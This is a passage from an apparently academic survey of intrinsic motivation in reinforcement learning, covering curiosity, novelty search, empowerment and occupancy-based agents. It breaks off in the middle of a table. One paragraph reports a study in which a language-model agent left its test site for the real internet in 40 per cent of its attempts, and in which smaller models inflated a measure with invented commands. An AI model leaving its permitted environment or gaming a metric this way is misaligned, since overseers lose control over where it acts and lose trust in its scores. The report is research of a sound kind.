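Here e₀ is the first error and e_T is the last. In the practice example, the five rewards add up to 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. However long the agent continues, its total reward can't exceed its real improvement. The prediction error for a random source can't fall below the source's entropy, so the agent can get only a limited total reward from noise.

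This result holds only if the designer measures error on a fixed set of test data and subtracts reward when the agent gets worse. Suppose the measured error for the television alternates between 0.52 and 0.48. If the designer penalises the agent for each rise, the rewards and penalties cancel. If the designer ignores the rises, the agent earns 0.04 every second session, or 2.0 over 100 sessions, which is more than the 0.80 it could earn by learning the skill. Another mistake is to measure progress on data the agent has chosen. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, this overstated the real improvement about fortyfold.

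Needing a fixed test seriously limits an open-ended agent, because the designer has to decide in advance what is worth predicting, and the reward runs out once the agent can predict it as well as possible. Measuring progress can also take a lot of computation, because the agent has to compare its models before and after learning. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) proposes subtracting a penalty for observation, action, computation and memory from the reward for progress. Csaky expects such an agent to accept the penalty for better sensors when they would lead to enough further learning, but this prediction comes from a research agenda and has not yet been shown experimentally.

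### Other ways to avoid noise

Information gain rewards the agent for changes in its beliefs. Houthooft and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution over possible models of the world, with parameters θ, and update the distribution after each observation. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one:

r = Σ p_new(θ) log₂ [p_new(θ) / p_old(θ)]

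Suppose the agent thinks a lever is equally likely to always open a door or never open it. The first pull shows which is true and gives 1 bit of information gain, and a second pull gives none. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair also gives no information gain, even though the agent can't predict the result. The agent therefore gets no more reward from the noisy television once it is sure that the static is random.

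This reward generally can't be calculated exactly for large networks, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it with a network that stores a distribution for each weight. Bellemare and colleagues point out that information gain can also fade too quickly. They prove that it is at most 1/N̂ when the agent's models meet certain conditions. After 100 visits, information gain is then at most 0.01, while a bonus of 1/√N̂ is still 0.1. An agent rewarded in proportion to information gain may therefore explore too little to guarantee finding a nearly optimal policy.

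Random network distillation is much cheaper. A network f with random, fixed weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce them. The reward is the squared error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers have no meaning, but the second network predicts them better for observations similar to those it has trained on, so its error measures novelty. The correct output for each observation never changes, so a coin toss can't keep the error high as it can for a model that predicts the future. Static could still keep the error high if each image differed enough from those the second network had trained on.

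An agent rewarded with both this bonus and the game score averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Agents that received only the bonus consistently found more than half the rooms. Once an agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach and survive.

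Two equally unfamiliar screens can receive different bonuses because a random network may be harder to imitate on one than on the other. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses this by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus should shrink. The calculation assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for similar states.

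In 2026, Mittal and Gupta compared several of these signals by using each as the reward for a program that chose which of 32 puzzle sources to train a model on. Twenty-four sources contained patterns the model could learn, and eight contained only noise. The program's method for choosing sources stayed the same throughout. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Reward | Share of training spent on noise | Final accuracy |
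|---|---|---|
| Progress on a fixed test | 22% | 0.387 |
| Random network distillation | 25% | 0.371 |
| Prediction error with Pathak and colleagues' representation | 18% | 0.347 |
| Ordinary prediction error | 50% | 0.338 |
| None (sources chosen at random) | 25% | 0.376 |
| None (noise sources excluded in advance) | 0% | 0.391 |

As expected, ordinary prediction error led the program to spend much more time on noise. But progress was the only reward that did better than choosing at random, and by just 0.011. Besides avoiding noise, an agent has to choose well among the things it can learn. With Pathak and colleagues' method, the program spent the least training on noise, yet the method came third of the four rewards.

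### Playing games out of curiosity

Burda and colleagues included the television maze in a large study, mainly of how agents behave when curiosity is their only reward. They tested 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to evaluate the agents afterwards. They also hid the end-of-game signal, because an agent can do well in some games just by staying alive. Dying only returned these agents to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

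Agents using Pathak and colleagues' representation scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, compared with 70 per cent for agents using a random representation. In Super Mario Bros., an agent playing 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When a curious agent controlled both sides in two-player Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the game program.

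Curiosity can raise an agent's score in the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick that disappears. The pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on, so an agent looking for something unpredictable keeps hitting bricks. Losing restores the original wall, which the agent knows well, so it also has a reason to avoid losing.

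This is good evidence that agents can learn complex skills without being given the goal those skills serve, but weaker evidence that curiosity leads to useful behaviour in general. Random play is a low standard, and some agents did worse, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues also point out that game designers deliberately lead players through new situations towards the goal, so an agent that seeks novelty can make progress without trying to win.

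In 2025, Runpeng Dai and colleagues applied the idea to language models by adding curiosity bonuses when training them to solve mathematics problems. One bonus was larger when the model assigned its own answer a low probability, and another was larger when several estimates of the answer's value differed. The bonuses improved results on a difficult mathematics competition by about three percentage points. On its own, a bonus for improbable text could have encouraged gibberish, so the reward for correct answers was still essential.

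### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the objective from the search itself. Their method is a form of evolutionary computation, in which a program tests a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes and repeats the process. "Best" usually means closest to an objective. In Lehman and Stanley (2011), *Abandoning Objectives*, it means most different from what earlier candidates did. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar past behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ:

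ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment, each candidate was a network that steered a robot, and its behaviour was the robot's final position. If k = 3 and the three nearest earlier robots finished 2, 3 and 4 units away, the robot's novelty is the average distance, 3. A robot that finishes in a dead end where many earlier robots finished might have a novelty of only 0.2.

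"Abandoning Objectives" (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared novelty search with a search that rewarded robots for finishing closer to the goal of a maze. The harder of the two mazes had a dead end near the goal, and the correct route first led away from the goal. Novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, and the goal-based search succeeded in 3. Randomly selecting which robots to copy succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. Novelty search also did better at evolving controllers for a two-legged walker.

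In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that this problem gets worse as objectives become more ambitious. Reaching a distant goal requires intermediate steps, or stepping stones, that may look nothing like the goal. A search that keeps only what resembles the goal discards these steps. In the maze, the robots that had started along the correct route looked like failures because they were further from the goal than those in the dead end.

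Stanley and Brian Woolley tested the argument with images from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they like. According to *NOVELEAT*, they tried to evolve some of these images again, using the finished image as the objective, but the results were never as sophisticated as the originals. This supports the view that a fixed objective can be a poor guide, but it doesn't show that the original search was aimless. Picbreeder's users could have had many aims and changed them whenever something interesting appeared.

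Novelty can mislead a search too. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to open two doors at the end. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would immediately give it new rooms to explore. Burda and colleagues found that their agent seldom saved the keys, because the bonus for doing so was too small and came too late.

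One objection to novelty search is that the designer sets a hidden goal by choosing how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position, and the goal was also a position. That choice clearly helped the search reach the goal. If they had counted left turns instead, the search would have rewarded robots for making a new number of left turns. But the description didn't rank the positions, and a robot in an unexplored corner could score as highly as one at the goal. The designer's choice is therefore better described as deciding which differences mattered than as setting a hidden goal. The experimenters did have a goal, which they used to decide when to stop the search.

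Another objection is that a search for novelty may never get anywhere useful because there is always something new. A closed maze limits this problem. If it has 200 distinguishable squares, the search will eventually run out of new ones. Describing each robot by its position at ten times, however, would allow up to 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, combinations, nearly all of them useless. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of a maze's outer wall, robots could find new positions by wandering outside, and novelty search rarely solved the maze.

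This objection is the stronger of the two. Novelty search works well when the designer can describe behaviour with a few relevant measurements and the world limits what can happen. The maze results show that an objective can hinder the search, but they come from a single maze built to be misleading, so they don't show how often this happens elsewhere.

### Novelty-seeking in people and changing worlds

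People and animals also explore when it doesn't benefit them. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys gave up rewards to get information that brought them none, and others in which adults kept exploring as the returns fell and the costs rose. We can't tell from these findings, or from the experiments in which hungry rats explored instead of eating, whether the reward for exploring comes from novelty, surprise or learning.

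In a 2025 study, Alireza Modirshanechi and colleagues separated these possibilities with a human version of the noisy television. Participants searched for rewards in an artificial environment with a highly random area that contained no rewards. They kept returning to this area, more persistently when they expected to find better rewards somewhere. An algorithm that seeks novelty predicted this pattern better than one that seeks information gain. People seem to rely at least partly on novelty, a signal that is easy to compute but can draw them towards noise.

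How long an agent keeps exploring also depends on whether its environment changes. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that received no task reward and learned to prefer what they had often experienced. On a fixed grid, the agents explored at first and then settled into a small area. When the researchers kept rearranging the grid, the agents remained uncertain about their preferences and continued to explore.

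## Rewards for control and for keeping options open

Most rewards for novelty and learning fade once an agent knows its surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out that an intrinsic reward based on what the agent could do next can guide behaviour even when there is nothing new to learn. An animal that knows its whole territory still has more choices in an open field than at the bottom of a pit, so a reward for having choices gives it a reason to climb out.

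### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. They treated the link between actions and observations as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of actions and "receives" an observation, and its empowerment is the largest number of bits that could get through:

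Emp(s) = max I(A; S′) = max [ H(S′) − H(S′|A) ]

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and S′ is what the agent observes after the last one. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the entropy of the observation minus the entropy that remains once we know the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences.

If each sequence of actions always has the same result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a large walled grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Away from the walls, its 25 two-step sequences lead to 13 different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. In a corner, they lead to only 6 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

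An agent that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment therefore leaves the corner. The number of cells it can reach within two steps rises from 6 to 8, then to 11, 12 and 13. Once the agent is at least two cells away from every wall, no neighbouring cell offers more, so it has no reason to keep moving. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns potential actions, so the agent calculates how it *could* affect the world without having to carry out any of those actions.

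Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose every action in one room sends the agent to one of five cells at random. The outcomes vary, but the agent's choice doesn't affect them, so its one-step empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment will avoid this room, just as it would ignore a noisy television. Salge and colleagues add that a place may seem noisy only because the agent hasn't learned how it works. An agent that avoids such a place could miss out on control it might have gained by exploring.

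Empowerment can also lead an agent to change its surroundings. Salge and colleagues put agents in a three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by Minecraft, that the agents could alter. Agents with different bodies left behind noticeably different structures, and the differences made sense given what each body could do. The researchers had to estimate empowerment from a sample of action sequences, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five actions to choose from, there are 25 sequences of two steps and almost 10 million of ten.

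### The maximum occupancy principle

Moreno-Bote's group proposed rewarding agents for using their options as well as having them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to follow as wide a variety of future paths as it can, where a path is a sequence of actions and the states they lead to. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, derive their measure of variety from three conditions:

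- Following a path should count for more if the path is less probable.
- The amount should change smoothly with the path's probability.
- The expected amount for a whole path should be the sum of the expected amounts for its parts.

Probabilities multiply along a path, so the last condition requires a logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. Suppose an agent chooses an action half the time, and a particular result follows that action a quarter of the time. This path has a probability of 1/8, and −log₂(1/8) is 3 bits, with 1 bit from the action and 2 from the result. The average of −log p over all paths is their entropy, so the agent maximises path entropy.

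With a discount factor γ and a weight α, the value of starting in state s and following policy π is

V_π(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( H(A|sₜ) + α·H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The sum covers all future steps t. H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's actions, and H(S′|s, a) is the transition entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next state is after the agent acts. If α = 0, the agent is rewarded only for variety in its own actions. A larger α also rewards it for unpredictable state transitions.

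### Why entropy adds up

In an MDP, what happens next depends only on the present state. The entropy of a ten-step path is therefore the entropy of its first five steps plus the average entropy of its last five, given the state in which the first five ended.

Empowerment doesn't add up like this. On the open grid, one step gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment wherever the agent is. Two steps give 3.70 bits rather than 4.64, because some sequences end in the same cell, such as left then right and right then left. The entropy of two moves chosen at random, by contrast, is exactly 4.64 bits. Moreno-Bote and colleagues note that the mutual information between whole action sequences and whole state sequences generally doesn't add up either, because the early and late parts can share information that the state in the middle doesn't capture.

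Because path entropy adds up, we can write the value of a state in terms of the states one step later:

V_π(s) = H(A|s) + E[ α·H(S′|s, a) + γ·V_π(s′) ]

This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for solving an MDP. A program can begin with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly update each one from its neighbours. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure always converges to the one correct answer. The best policy is then

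π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), where Q(s, a) = α·H(S′|s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

with entropies in nats. Q is the value of taking action a, apart from the entropy of the choice itself. The same policy applies at every step, so the designer doesn't have to decide when the agent's activity ends. With empowerment, the designer has to choose the number of steps n, and the agent ignores anything further away.

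### Seeking food without a reward for it

An agent built this way receives no reward for eating or staying alive, but it will usually do both. Suppose α = 0 and the agent is one step from starving, with five possible actions. One action leads to food, after which, for simplicity, it can choose freely among five actions forever. The other four lead to death, where it can only stay still, so death has zero entropy at every step and a value of zero.

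Each step of free choice adds ln 5 = 1.61 nats, so a life of free choice has a value of ln 5/(1 − γ), or 16.1 when γ = 0.9. The best policy then gives going to the food a weight of 5⁹ = 1,953,125 and each of the other four actions a weight of 1, so the agent fails to go to the food about twice in a million choices. After it has eaten, it chooses at random among all five actions because they are equally good.

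This agent's goal-directedness, as measured by MEG, would therefore rise with its hunger, from zero when it is well fed to almost the maximum when it is starving.

The agent's survival depends on how far ahead it looks. With γ = 0.5, the food has a weight of only 5 against the same four weights of 1, so the agent eats 56 per cent of the time and starves otherwise. Much of its food-seeking also comes from the designers, who gave it a limited store of energy and made an empty store a terminal state.

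A small change to the objective can remove the preference for staying alive. Some reinforcement learning methods use relative entropy, which compares the agent's policy with a default policy. If the default policy picks every available action with equal probability, the reward at each step is H(A|s) − ln(number of available actions). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent with this reward no longer prefers states with many actions. It can't score above zero anywhere, and it scores zero when dead, so it has no reason to prefer life. Maximising entropy leads to survival only if entropy counts as a gain over having no choice.

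Moreno-Bote and colleagues compare the occupancy principle with giving an agent an infinite penalty for dying. They expect the penalty to produce a deterministic policy that keeps the agent as far from danger as possible. An agent that maximises path entropy should instead use the whole safe space, including parts fairly close to the edge.

### Other theories as variations

In their 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues present several other theories of intrinsic motivation as variations of the path entropy formula:

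| Theory | What the agent seeks | Change to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | Varied actions and states | None (α is often 0 or 1) |
| Empowerment | Control over later observations | α is negative |
| Information gain | Changes in what it knows | The state represents its knowledge, and α is large |
| Free energy principle | States close to a preferred set | α is large, action entropy is absent, and there is an extra term for preferred states |
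| Causal entropic forces | Varied final states | There is a fixed horizon, and α is large |

The match with empowerment is only approximate. With α = −1, the agent's reward at each step is H(A|s) − H(S′|s, a), whereas the mutual information between its action and the next state is H(S′|s) − H(S′|s, a). The two are equal if every action leads somewhere different. They differ in the corner of the grid, where two of the five moves run into a wall and have the same result as staying put. An agent choosing evenly among the five still gets 2.32 bits of action entropy, but it can reach only three cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The reward also depends on how the agent actually chooses its actions, whereas empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all the ways it could choose them.

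Information gain isn't additive over time either, so the review also describes this match as an approximation. A large α rewards surprising changes in belief, but these aren't always useful.

Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that agents act to avoid surprising observations and stay in states that suit them, such as a healthy range of body temperatures. In the version the review uses, the agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of states it expects, p, and a preferred distribution, q. The negative of this divergence is H(p) + E[log q(s′)], where the first term is transition entropy and the second is an ordinary extrinsic reward for being in preferred states. This objective is fairly close to that of the occupancy principle, but much of the agent's behaviour comes from q, which the occupancy principle doesn't have. Gottwald and Braun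 (2020) also warn that models of intelligent agents use two essentially different notions of free energy, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed causal entropic forces in 2013. The review treats them as maximising the entropy of the final state, which it obtains by keeping one term of the sum and making α large. But that term measures only the randomness of the last transition. On a grid where every move works as intended, the term is zero, even though an agent moving at random could end up in many different cells. The term and the entropy of the final state are related, but one isn't simply a special case of the other.

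The theories have much in common. Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats empowerment, the free energy principle and maximum occupancy as ways of maximising entropy under constraints. According to *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), Kiefer argues that the free energy principle and maximum occupancy differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit. Under the free energy principle, this constraint is part of the agent's preferences, while under maximum occupancy it comes from the terminal states. This seems right, and it makes the claim that occupancy agents have no preferences less striking, because someone still has to decide which states count as death.

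### The dark room and the grand roulette

Moreno-Bote and colleagues use extreme cases to show how the theories differ. For the free energy principle, they describe a dark room with water, food and shelter. Someone who wants only to stay in comfortable, predictable states has no reason to leave it.

Defenders of the free energy principle can reply that agents also act to reduce their uncertainty. Active inference, the theory of action based on the principle, includes a term for this. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect this term to make an agent explore widely if it is surrounded by uncertainty. But an agent in a dark room it already understands would still have little reason to leave, unless its preferences included seeing other places.

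The trap for an agent following the occupancy principle is a roulette wheel with a huge number of possible bets. Choosing at random among 1,000 bets gives log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits of action entropy per spin, compared with 2.32 bits for a step on the grid. The agent would leave the table to avoid starving, then return immediately.

Entropy counts options regardless of how much they differ. If a designer divided "step left" into 100 barely distinguishable steps, a place where the agent could step left would become much more attractive. Novelty search similarly depends on how the designer describes behaviour. Empowerment is less vulnerable to this problem, because actions that lead to the same observation don't count separately. But an agent seeking empowerment would still be drawn to a roulette wheel on which every bet had a visibly different result.

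### Simulated agents

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the occupancy principle in several simulated worlds. In one, an agent moved around four rooms, each with food in a corner. It had nine actions and could store up to 100 units of energy, and each step used one unit. They compared it with an agent rewarded for food. They added enough random actions to the second agent's behavior that both agents survived equally long.

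Over 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent went into all four rooms, while the reward agent stayed near one food source most of the time. An agent that always moved at random starved before exploring much. The occupancy agent went to the food with almost no variation when its energy was low.

The researchers also made one room noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents spent more time in this room when transition entropy had more weight in their objective. Looking further ahead reduced that time, because agents couldn't reliably get to food from there.

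In another world, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat to reach its food. It often drew the cat around an obstacle and then took the food while the way was clear. The mouse circled the obstacle clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. An agent that received 1 point for each step it stayed alive used the same trick, but went clockwise 90 per cent of the time.

In a third task, the agents had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the attempt ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The agent rewarded for staying alive held the pole nearly still. The occupancy agent kept swinging it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. A simulated four-legged robot likewise learned to walk, jump and spin without a reward for any of these.

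The occupancy agents stayed alive as long as the reward agents while doing many more things. This result matters more than the variety alone, which the occupancy agents were built to produce. The reward agents needed added random actions to vary at all, and those actions were as likely near a predator as in a safe place, whereas the occupancy agents varied their behaviour most when it was safe.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also report what they call a basic form of altruism. An agent could open or close a fence that confined its randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time when transition entropy had no weight, and nearly all the time when transition entropy had the same weight as action entropy. "Altruism" is too generous a word. The pet's position was part of the agent's state, so letting the pet move freely made that state less predictable, and a ball rolling around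 at random would have had the same effect.

The researchers then compared occupancy with the rival theories. The empowerment agent in the four rooms went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it kept the pole upright, because it could reach the largest number of different positions from there. The free energy agent also did very little. The researchers proved that its best policy was deterministic, apart from ties. In a deterministic world, this agent was equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive. So at least this version of the free energy principle gives an agent a fixed goal in the ordinary sense.

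### When the agent can't see the food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the theories again in 2026, using a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source might or might not have food at any moment. The agent could check a source only by visiting it, so it kept a running estimate of how likely each one was to have food.

The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources, and its actions became much less random when its energy fell to 15 units or less, out of a maximum of 30. The active inference agent settled near one source, where it could eat and be sure of what it observed. The empowerment agent planned five steps ahead, so at one source it couldn't take into account the other, which was eight steps away. Planning ten steps ahead would have required far more computation.

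The researchers also varied how strictly the active inference agent chose the action it rated best. At the least strict setting, its visits had an entropy of 2.7 nats, equivalent to spreading its time evenly over about 15 of the 25 cells. At the strictest setting, this fell to 0.7 nats, or about two cells, but the agent lived longer. At one setting in between, its actions were about as random as the occupancy agent's and it survived for a similar time, but it switched between food sources only 3.8 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent.

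This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because it doesn't force the active inference agent to be deterministic. It also shows that an agent can move unpredictably without exploring widely. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe the occupancy principle as having no parameter to tune, but they chose a discount factor and gave transition entropy no weight. The active inference agent in this test had only one preference, which was to avoid running out of energy. Adding a preference for visiting both corners might have changed the result.

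### Empowerment in a crafting game

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) tested whether people seek empowerment. They analysed 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game that begins with water, fire, earth and air. Players combine two elements at a time to try to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements in total. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, and the game gives no points.

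Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. This definition is simpler than the original but keeps the same idea. Players can't know these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate from the words' meanings which combinations would work and what they would make.

They then compared each combination a player tried with one the player could have tried but didn't. Empowerment predicted the choices with a weight of 0.38. Uncertainty, which favours elements the player has seldom used, had a weight of 0.22, although the method couldn't fully distinguish it from random exploration. Players also strongly tended to reuse elements they had just used, but the weight for empowerment was similar, at 0.40, after accounting for this. Players were more likely to keep playing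 after making an element with high empowerment, and less likely after merely making something new.

Some of the effect could come from players choosing combinations they expected to work. To test this, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures. The weight for empowerment was still clearly above zero, but it was only 0.08. This analysis used the game's true structure instead of the networks' estimates, so its weight isn't strictly comparable with the one based on those estimates. Still, it suggests that empowerment had a modest influence beyond the hope of success.

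The researchers also tested two simpler versions of the game. One kept the familiar names and pictures, and the other replaced them with scrambled pictures and meaningless words such as "Vode". Empowerment had a weight of 0.30 in the familiar version and −0.05 in the meaningless one. People apparently need to understand what things are before they can tell which ones will open up possibilities.

This is good evidence that people consider future options when they explore, but weaker evidence that they value options for their own sake. The point of the game is to collect elements, and a player who wanted only to collect as many as possible would also prefer "human" to "alien".

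In Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, language models played the same game for 500 moves. On average, people found 42 elements, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama models found 25 and 9. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave almost no weight to empowerment, and making their answers more random didn't change that. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before it answers, gave empowerment more weight than people did and found 177 elements. All of these models are now old, but the difference between o1 and the others suggests that using empowerment takes some thinking ahead.

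### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much language models influence their surroundings when they use websites and other tools. It estimates "effective empowerment", the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the current state. Unlike the original empowerment measure, this depends on what the agent actually does rather than the most influence it could have.

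Counting states doesn't work with text, because the same state can be described in many ways. Song and colleagues therefore trained a network to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. They then estimated how much knowing the agent's action, as well as its current state, improved predictions of a later state.

In a small grid world with movable boxes, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when the researchers stopped asking the model to reason in writing before acting. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, it fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits. In three of the four areas of WebArena, a test of web browsing, models with higher empowerment did better at their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping area showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more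 on reasoning about prices than on getting around the site. With all four areas combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

The measure was also higher when an agent gained access to more of its environment. In one version of the test, agents had to find a hidden username and password to log in, and GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.09. Average mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. The benchmark gave no reward for logging in, so the researchers could detect an important step without listing it in advance.

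High empowerment scores can also be misleading. One of the Qwen models did badly on tasks on a copy of Reddit but had fairly high empowerment. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it had left the test site for the real internet, where it could reach many more pages. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages. Their actions affected what they saw next but didn't help anyone.

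Song and colleagues call the measure goal-agnostic because the calculation doesn't use the agent's task or reward. The agents did have goals, though, because the researchers gave them many different tasks, which helped vary their actions in the same state. As with Hafez and colleagues' definition of agency, an agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, however skilfully it acted.

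An agent can also be trained to increase someone else's empowerment instead of its own. In Ellis, Myers and colleagues' *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a language model learns to increase the empowerment of the person it is helping. This objective is fixed, but it leaves the choice of goals to the user.

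## Agents that set their own goals

An autotelic agent generates its own goals and practises reaching them. The name combines the Greek words for "self" and "end". These agents are the clearest example of the middle position on whether agency requires a goal, that an agent needs goals but nobody has to assign them.

One reason to have goals is that they make an agent persist. Without a reward, a learning agent often takes one random action after another. Machado and Bowling (2016), in *Learning Purposeful Behaviour in the Absence of Rewards*, wanted agents that could instead commit to a behaviour for an extended period.

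Goals also help an agent find the few actions that have interesting effects. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (Péré, Sigaud and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm and a ball. Most random sequences of motor commands miss the ball, so an arm that chooses commands at random learns little about moving it. If the arm instead chooses random positions for the ball and tries to move it there, it keeps returning to the movements that touch the ball.

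### How the loop works

The agent first samples a goal g from its goal space, the set of all goals it could have. For the arm, this set might be every position on the table where the ball could end up.

The agent then follows a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s, g), which depends on both the state and the current goal, so it can use the same policy to push a ball left for one goal and right for another.

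When the attempt ends, the agent judges the result with an internal test. The test may give 1 for success and 0 for failure, or measure how far the outcome was from the target.

The next step, hindsight relabelling, lets the agent learn from failure. Suppose the arm tries to move the ball 30 cm to the right, but the ball rolls 10 cm to the left. The attempt missed its target by 40 cm, but it did move the ball 10 cm to the left, so the agent stores it as a success at that goal. If the agent later wants the ball 12 cm to the left, it can start from this movement, which misses by only 2 cm, and improve on it.

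Finally, the agent updates its policy and its way of choosing goals, and samples another goal.

Choosing goals at random can work surprisingly well, even if many of them are impossible. Péré and colleagues explain that a random target often lies beyond anything the agent has achieved. The agent then varies the movement that came closest, and some variations produce new outcomes, such as sending a ball further than before, without the agent having to measure novelty.

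### Where goal spaces come from

The simplest way to define an agent's goal space is for the designer to list the features that goals can refer to, such as a ball's coordinates. In doing so, the designer also tells the agent that the ball matters. Péré and colleagues report that every earlier system they knew of that set its own goals used a goal space designed by hand.

Researchers tested whether an agent could learn its goal space instead of being given one designed by hand. A simulated arm had to discover how to move and rotate an object that it saw only as pixels. The agent first watched images of the object in different positions, and a neural network learned to compress each image into a few numbers. The agent then chose points in this compressed space as its goals. The researchers measured how evenly the outcomes it produced covered the range of physically possible outcomes. With some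 types of network, it explored about as well as an agent with a hand-designed goal space.

The agent still depended on the researchers to show it a suitable range of images. Its goal space also didn't change once it began to act, so it couldn't develop new kinds of goals from what it discovered.

Machado and Bowling derived goals from changes in the agent's own observations. Their agent wanders about and records how each observation differs from the last. A statistical method then groups features that tend to change together. If the agent happens to leave a building, for example, the light, the temperature and the ground all change, and the method combines these changes into one goal that amounts to "outside the building". The reward for pursuing it is

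r = e · (φ(s′) − φ(s))

where φ lists the features of a state and e is the direction of change that defines the goal. The reward is higher when the latest change matches e more closely.

Once the agent has learned to produce a change, it can use the whole skill as a single action. Events that were rare become common, so the agent wanders further and finds new changes to turn into goals. In a toy example, a simulated ring of 4,096 positions with no rewards, later skills carried the agent further from its starting point.

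Goals can also be sentences. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, point out that a goal given as an image of a garden includes the colour of the sky, which the agent can't control, whereas "go to the garden" leaves it out. An agent can also recombine words, so one that knows how to pick up an apple can set itself the goal of picking up a carrot. The drawback is that language can describe an enormous number of goals, many of them impossible.

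### Choosing what to practise

With so many possible goals, an agent needs a way to avoid wasting time on those it has mastered and those it will never reach. Many autotelic agents use learning progress, not as a reward but to decide what to practise. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define an agent's competence C(g) as its probability of reaching goal g, and measure absolute learning progress as

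ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The absolute value makes a falling success rate count too, because it means the agent is forgetting something it could do before.

Suppose a household robot has three goals: picking up a cup, which it has mastered; pouring water, which it is learning; and changing the colour of the sky, which it can never do. It spreads 30 of every 100 attempts evenly over the three goals and divides the other 70 in proportion to its learning progress on each. The table shows how its success rates change and how it divides its next 100 attempts.

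| Stage | Cup: success rate | Water: success rate | Sky: success rate | Next attempts (cup, water, sky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
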